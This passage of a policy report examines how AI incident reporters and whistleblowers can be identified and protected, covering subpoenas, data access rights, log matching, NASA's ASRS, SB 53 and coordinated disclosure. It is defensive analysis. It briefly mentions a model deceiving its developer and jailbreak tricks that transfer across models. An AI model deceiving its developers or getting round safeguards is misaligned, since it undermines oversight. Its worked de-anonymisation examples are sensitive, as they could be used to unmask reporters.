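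The FTC also plans to send demands to other AI organisations, which Curi's source did not name. Any outside evaluators or whistleblower support groups among them may know the names of more people who made reports than the companies do. The FTC generally has to keep what it collects out of public view, but it can share documents with other agencies and Congress, and use them in court.

If a regulator sues the company, the company may demand the names of the people who reported it. The government can rely on the *informer's privilege*, which lets it withhold the identity of people who report violations of law to the officials who enforce it. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that this privilege must give way when the name is relevant and helpful to the defence, or essential to a fair decision. The Court overturned Albert Roviaro's conviction over a drug deal because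 the prosecution had withheld the name of the informer, who was the only other participant in the deal.

An engineer who told a regulator where to find the 14 missing runs is in a better position than that informer, because the regulator can use the logs to prove its case. If she were the only witness to a manager's order to hide them, the company would have a stronger argument for knowing her name. The government holds the privilege and can waive it without her consent. The privilege doesn't cover reports made only to a nonprofit or a company hotline, and it may not cover a report of a danger that breaks no law. It also ends once the people she reported know who she is.

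### When the accused asks for his file in Europe

In the EU, a person accused in a report may be able to see it without filing a lawsuit. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and an allegation against a manager is partly data about him. He can also ask for any available information about where the data came from, which could include the reporter's name. The company may refuse to the extent that a copy would harm other people's rights, and the EU Whistleblower Directive requires it to keep the reporter's identity secret.

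A German case showed that a company can't withhold data just by appealing to secrecy in general terms. A senior employee of the carmaker Daimler, who was also contesting his dismissal, asked for data that included the file of an internal investigation. Daimler refused, partly to protect whistleblowers. In December 2018 the labour court of appeal in Stuttgart accepted that a whistleblower's interest in secrecy could outweigh the employee's right to see his data, but said Daimler had to explain which information it was withholding and why. Daimler had not done so, and the court ordered it to provide the data.

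Daimler appealed to Germany's Federal Labour Court, but the appeal ended without a judgment, apparently because the parties settled. In another case in December 2021, the same court rejected a request for an employee's "performance and behaviour data" as too vague to enforce. The claim against Daimler had used similar wording, which weakens the Stuttgart ruling as a precedent.

Lawmakers have since strengthened the case for refusing access requests. The Directive, adopted in 2019, encourages member states to restrict data access where necessary to stop people from finding out who reported them. Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act, in force since July 2023, makes the reporter's identity confidential, and German data protection law already exempted from access requests any information that an organisation must legally keep secret. Italian law blocks access requests that would genuinely endanger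 the reporter's confidentiality, but lets the accused ask the data protection authority to check the file on their behalf.

The German act, however, does not protect the identity of someone who reports false information deliberately or through gross negligence. An accused manager who wants the name may therefore argue that the report was grossly negligent, and the company would have to judge that claim before answering him. An honest engineer who misread an evaluation should still be protected, but she might have to wait for a court to confirm this.

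A company can often answer a data access request without copying the report. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a "copy" means a faithful reproduction of the person's data, and includes whole documents only where the person needs them to understand that data. If a report accuses a manager over 14 missing runs, the company could tell him about the allegation and give him the evidence from the logs. It could withhold the words "I objected", which describe the reporter, and would not have to reveal her writing style.

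A reporter can use the same right to look for signs that the company is trying to identify her. In another 2023 case, about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice ruled that a person can learn when and why an organisation's staff consulted his data, though usually not who did. An engineer in Dublin could ask her employer for the dates and purposes of any searches through her records. The request might draw attention to her, so it is more useful once the company has begun to treat her badly than in the week after she reports.

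### One subpoena, three hosts

Suppose someone reports an evaluation on 3 March through a reporting site, using her own laptop at home and not using Tor. The operator with 1,200 staff learns of the report from a regulator's questions. Sixty people had access to the evaluation's result. On 20 April the operator subpoenas the site's outside host for everything about the report. The operator gets more or less depending on how the host was set up.

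| | Host with full logs | Host with only encrypted text | Host that deleted everything on 24 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report | Text, attachments and later messages | Unreadable data, its size and the date it arrived | Nothing, unless a backup survives |
| Her connection | Her home IP address and the exact time | Nothing, because the host never recorded it | Nothing |
| Her contact details | The email address she gave for replies | None | Nothing |
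| What staff can say under oath | Whatever they read | How the system works | Whatever they remember |
| People who still fit | 1 | 48 | 60 |
| Bits of information gained | log₂(60/1) = 5.9 | log₂(60/48) = 0.3 | 0 |

If the operator has full logs, it can take the reporter's IP address to her internet provider and get her name, if she is the only employee in her household. A court applying the unmasking tests might prevent this, but only if the host or the reporter objects in time.

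A subpoena to a host that stores only encrypted text can still reveal the date of a report. If the report is dated 3 March, and 12 of the 60 people with access to the result it describes first opened that result after 3 March, the AI company can rule those 12 out. The company can then subpoena whoever holds the decryption key. If the report's recipient holds it, a court could order the recipient to decrypt the report.

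The third host deleted the report after 21 days, four weeks before the subpoena arrived and while it had no reason to expect one. It can answer truthfully that it has nothing, and should not face a penalty. Its staff can still be called to testify, so someone who spoke to the reporter by phone might have to describe the conversation. If the host had deleted reports after 60 days, it would still have had this one when the subpoena arrived on 20 April, and would have had to keep it. Deleting it on 21 April could have put the host in contempt of court.

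A short retention schedule also limits how many other reporters a subpoena can reach. A host that receives 100 reports a year and deletes each one after 21 days holds about six reports at any time, while one that keeps them for five years holds 500.

Deletion can also hurt the reporter. If the operator dismisses her in May and she sues, the host can no longer confirm what she sent or when. She would need either the regulator's copy or her own copy plus a dated fingerprint of it she had stored elsewhere.

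## Incident reports from users, researchers and companies

An AI company may be able to search its own logs to identify a user who reported it, without needing a subpoena. A chatbot's operator usually has a record of what each account typed, what the model answered and when. Someone who has never worked for the company can therefore be as easy to identify as an employee.

Incident reports come from users, outside researchers, business customers and the operator itself. When the operator reports its own incident to a regulator, confidentiality mainly protects its trade secrets and the people affected. Everyone else may have reason to keep their name from the operator. It can't fire them, but it can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. A business whose product runs on the operator's model could lose that product. Bommasani and colleagues quote earlier research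 which found that companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws.

The operator also has legitimate reasons to look for the reporter's account. It may need the whole conversation to find the fault, or want to warn other users who got the same answer. Developers told Longpre and colleagues they wanted a better way to identify the session in which a flaw appeared, such as an automatically generated link. Such a link could save an engineer hours of searching, but it would also lead to the reporter's account.

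### From a quoted answer to an account

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot in Welsh how much paracetamol to give a four-year-old, and it answers 2,400 milligrams, about ten times the usual dose. She reports the answer word for word, with the time, 14:32 on 9 June. The service has 10 million accounts and handles 100 million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is in Welsh. For simplicity, assume the requests matching each clue come from different accounts.

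| What the operator knows about the reporter | Accounts that fit | Bits this clue supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Has an account | 10,000,000 | – |
| Sent a request at 14:32 on 9 June | about 69,000 | 7.2 |
| Wrote in Welsh | 7 | 13.3 |
| Received the quoted answer | 1 | 2.8 |

Many services attach a request number to each answer for programmers' use, and that number alone would identify the account. A link to a shared conversation would also identify the account that created it. The account may not be in the user's real name, but the operator often has a payment card, phone number or IP address for it. If she used a hospital's business account, the operator would learn which hospital, and the hospital's own logs might then identify her.

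She can hide much better by paraphrasing the answer and giving only the month. The service handled 3 billion requests in June, 300,000 of them in Welsh. If one in 1,000 of those asked about a child's medicine, 300 requests match her report. But the operator can have a model read all 300 answers and pick out the dangerous ones. If the fault appears once in 50 answers, only six will contain it. Paraphrasing gives weak protection against a rare fault, because the operator can search for the fault instead of the words. Leaving out the language would hide her among far more people, but if the fault occurs only in Welsh, the engineers might never find it.

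A trusted intermediary can protect the researcher better by reproducing the fault from its own account and sending the operator the question, time and answer from that test. The operator could still find the six accounts from June, but it would have no particular reason to think that any of their users had complained. The intermediary should write a new question, because the operator could find the researcher by searching for her exact wording.

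Reproducing a fault takes time because a model can answer the same prompt differently on each attempt. If the fault appears once in 50 answers, the intermediary needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the operator has changed the model since June, the fault may never reappear.

Reports about AI agents, which carry out long tasks using other software, are even harder to keep confidential. *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that an agent's failure can unfold over many steps and depend on its memory, its tools and data it encountered while running. The paper recommends that incident records include the full message history and the agent's actual use of tools. An investigator may be unable to understand the failure without these details, but together they would identify almost any user.

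Waiting until the operator has deleted its logs would also protect the researcher. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, and an operator may keep them longer. But the evidence would disappear with the logs, and in this example about six people a month would receive a dangerous answer in the meantime.

An intermediary cannot reproduce an event that happened only once. If a child went to hospital after taking the wrong dose, the date and the injury could identify the family, who may be better off consulting a lawyer than filling in an anonymous form.

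### How NASA keeps pilots' names from the regulator

American aviation set up a go-between in the 1970s, although it was the regulator that pilots feared. An incident at United Airlines in October 1974 foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514, but the warning stayed within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The crash that December killed all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme the next year. It recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by the pilots' association AOPA. It therefore asked NASA, which knows aviation but doesn't license pilots, to receive the reports.

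The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 and works as follows.

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report online or by post. A strip at the top of the form contains the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date and time. Two analysts screen it within five working days, looking for urgent hazards and for crimes or accidents.
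3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something.
4. NASA returns the stamped strip to the reporter and keeps no copy.
5. NASA removes anything that could help identify the reporter or other people involved. Records in its public database give the month and a six-hour period instead of the exact time.
6. NASA destroys the original report.

A report to ASRS is therefore confidential at first and becomes anonymous when NASA returns the strip to the reporter. After that, NASA can't reveal the reporter's name, but it also can't ask follow-up questions. The reporter can use the strip to prove that they filed the report, just as they could use a sealed commitment for a digital report.

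The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them in enforcement, according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation. But it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
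- The FAA has not found the reporter in violation in the previous five years.
- The reporter can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The returned strip provides the proof for the last condition.

Reports of crimes and accidents get none of this protection, and NASA tells people not to submit them to ASRS. NASA sends any crime reports it receives to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and any accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached.

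The FAA stated in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The claim is plausible because NASA holds each name only briefly, although the FAA is not a neutral judge of its own programme.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends alerts, with identifying details removed, to organisations that can. After one such alert in 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport said it would repaint, enlarge and move a marking that was hard to see in bad weather. According to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has issued over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports. That is about one alert for every 280 reports. The volume also makes it harder to work out who filed a report, a protection that a new AI scheme with ten reports a month would lack.

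An AI version would also need to edit its alerts more strictly than ASRS does. ASRS concentrates on keeping names from the regulator, because an airline generally knows who was flying. An AI scheme would have to check whether the operator could match each alert to its logs, as the operator could with the Welsh question.

Researchers need a *safe harbour* rather than a waiver of penalties. A safe harbour is a promise not to ban or sue people who test a system in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates called for one in an open letter in March 2024, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

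### Hospitals and European airlines

American hospitals keep error reports confidential through legal privilege more than by deleting names. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send these reports to a patient safety organisation listed by the federal government. Courts generally can't admit the reports as evidence or order anyone to produce them, and they are exempt from public records requests. In a criminal case, a judge can allow a report to be used after reviewing it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The privilege does not cover patients' medical records or other documents that the hospital keeps separately.

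This protects the hospital and its staff from outsiders, but does little to hide a nurse from her employer, because she usually files her report through the hospital's own system. The hospital isn't allowed to punish her for reporting in good faith, but it may well know who she is. A similar law for AI could encourage companies to share their mistakes without fear of lawsuits. But it wouldn't help a user who wants to stay hidden from the company, and lawmakers would have to make sure injured people could still obtain the original logs.

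In EU aviation, too, the employer often receives the report. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots and other aviation staff to report certain occurrences within 72 hours, usually to the organisation they work for, and lets them report others voluntarily. The organisation may share personal details beyond its designated report handlers only when absolutely necessary for a safety investigation. National databases must not contain names or addresses. Under an approach known as *just culture*, employers may not penalise staff because of what a report reveals, except for wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

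*Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the regulation as evidence that the law can require reports and still treat reporters leniently, and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a related proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting under the AI Act from liability and to set up independent investigators. The reasoning is that when the same body plays several roles, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. One objection is that a company could escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it. Aviation rules address this by excluding deliberate violations and crimes from protection.

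Removing names, as the EU rule requires, would not be enough for AI services. The report about paracetamol contains no name but still identifies an account.

### Incident reports in California and the EU

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the state's confidential portal for critical safety incidents, which it describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

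SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, requires the Office of Emergency Services' reporting form to ask for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. The bill doesn't list the reporter's name among the required items. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review reports from the public, so a user's warning could go unread.

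Like employees' reports, incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, but the exemption does not rule out a subpoena in a lawsuit. SB 53 protects companies' information more explicitly than users' names. The office must limit access to companies' reports on internal use to staff who need to see them, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule for a user's incident report. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year. It must leave out trade secrets and security details, but SB 53 doesn't mention the reporter's confidentiality here, as it does for the Attorney General's report on employees' disclosures.

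Most problems that users encounter would not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. If a chatbot recommended the wrong dose of paracetamol, a child could die without the incident meeting it. The definition covers only one kind of incident that need not have hurt anyone, a model deceiving its developer, and users are unlikely to see it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

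Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. They have 2 days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone dies and 15 days otherwise. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, although the main requirements for high-risk systems start later. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office under separate rules.

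These laws mostly deal with harm that has already happened, while ASRS collects near misses and sends accidents elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

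A user in the EU can complain to the AI Office, but not anonymously. The European Commission promises confidentiality and will refer a complaint to a national authority only with the complainant's consent. The Office's complaints tool is open to any person or organisation. It covers AI systems that the Office alone supervises, but does not accept complaints about breaches of the rules for general-purpose models.

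Businesses that build products on general-purpose AI models have a separate route, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They must email a signed form and explain why they qualify. The Commission handles these complaints confidentially too, but the facts of a complaint may reveal its source. For example, if a small firm complains that a supplier refused it certain documents, the supplier will probably remember which firm asked for them.

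The Office's anonymous whistleblower tool is only for people with a professional connection to the company, so a private user or independent researcher without one can't use any of the three tools anonymously. They could instead ask a consumer group to complain in its own name, since organisations can use the complaints tool.

### Public forms and FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, mostly as they stood in the second half of 2025. Only three allowed anonymous reports.

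| System | Who runs it | Anonymous? | Shares or coordinates? | Route to publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | The operator, through a vendor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | The operator | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content report form | The operator | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | The operator, through a vendor | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Carnegie Mellon University | Yes | Yes | Yes |
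| CISA | US cybersecurity agency | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | US research nonprofit | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | AI vulnerability database | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | Mozilla | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Public incident database | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Public incident database | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | International organisation | No | Yes | Yes |

The first four send the report to the operator by design. For the others, "shares or coordinates" can mean contact with governments or other bodies as well as AI companies, so a "yes" does not always mean that the operator receives the report. CERT/CC and 0DIN coordinate with the affected company. The AI Incident Database does not, but the company can read the incidents it publishes. The database also has a leaderboard of people who submit reports, so submitting under a familiar name could identify someone who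 wants to stay anonymous.

Anonymity on Anthropic's form covers only the reporter's name. If she pastes in her prompt and the model's answer, Anthropic could search its logs for them.

Longpre and colleagues built a system, FLARE-AI, so that people don't have to fill in a different form for each company. A reporter completes one form and can download the report without the system storing it. She can also send it to the companies, government agencies and databases she chooses. When a report names a model, the software automatically adds the model's developer to the recipient list, so anyone who wants to keep a report from the developer should check the list before sending it.

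Contact details are optional on the form, but the file format description lists a reporter identifier as required, and the example file contains an email address. The system is meant to convert reporters' identifiers into one-way hashes. These would need to be computed with a secret value, because otherwise an operator could hash every customer's email address and look for a match.

FLARE-AI's design also includes a scan for personal information in the reporter's text. The scan should catch a phone number, but it probably won't flag less obvious clues to the reporter's identity, such as a question in Welsh. Databases receive only public information, while developers get the full technical details. Developers need those details to fix the problem, but they could also match them against their logs to identify the reporter.

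### Telling the operator without naming the reporter

The operator should normally hear about a fault quickly, because often no one else can fix it. In the paracetamol example, a two-month delay would mean about 12 additional dangerous answers. Other companies may need to know too, since tricks that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

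In *coordinated disclosure*, a long-established practice in computer security, the reporter tells a coordinator, which privately contacts all the affected companies and gives them time to fix the problem before anyone publishes it. CERT/CC, for example, usually allows 45 days. Its practice has been to give companies the reporter's name unless asked not to, so a reporter who wants her name withheld should say so in her first message.

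To protect the researcher, the coordinator would withhold her prompt, the exact time and any request number. It would reproduce the wrong dose with a new question, try that question on other companies' models, and send each affected company the example from the coordinator's own account. The engineers would get the model version, how the model was accessed, the language and an answer they can examine. If they asked for more, the coordinator would check with the researcher before sharing anything that might help identify her. The coordinator could also test the fix from its own account.

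If the coordinator can't reproduce the fault, it can ask the operator to check all its answers about children's medicines in less widely used languages. The engineers might then find the six wrong answers themselves, without learning which one prompted the request. This check takes more work than looking up one conversation, and the operator may give a vague request low priority.

Sometimes the operator needs the original log to diagnose a failure, for example when an agent has deleted a hospital's files and nobody can work out why. The reporter must then decide whether the danger justifies giving the operator the request number. Before she shares it, the coordinator can ask the operator to agree in writing to use the log only for the repair, to keep it from the staff who enforce its terms of service, and to leave the reporter's account open. The FAA makes a comparable promise to pilots,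 backed by a federal regulation. The operator's promise would need an enforceable contract and a record of who opened the log.
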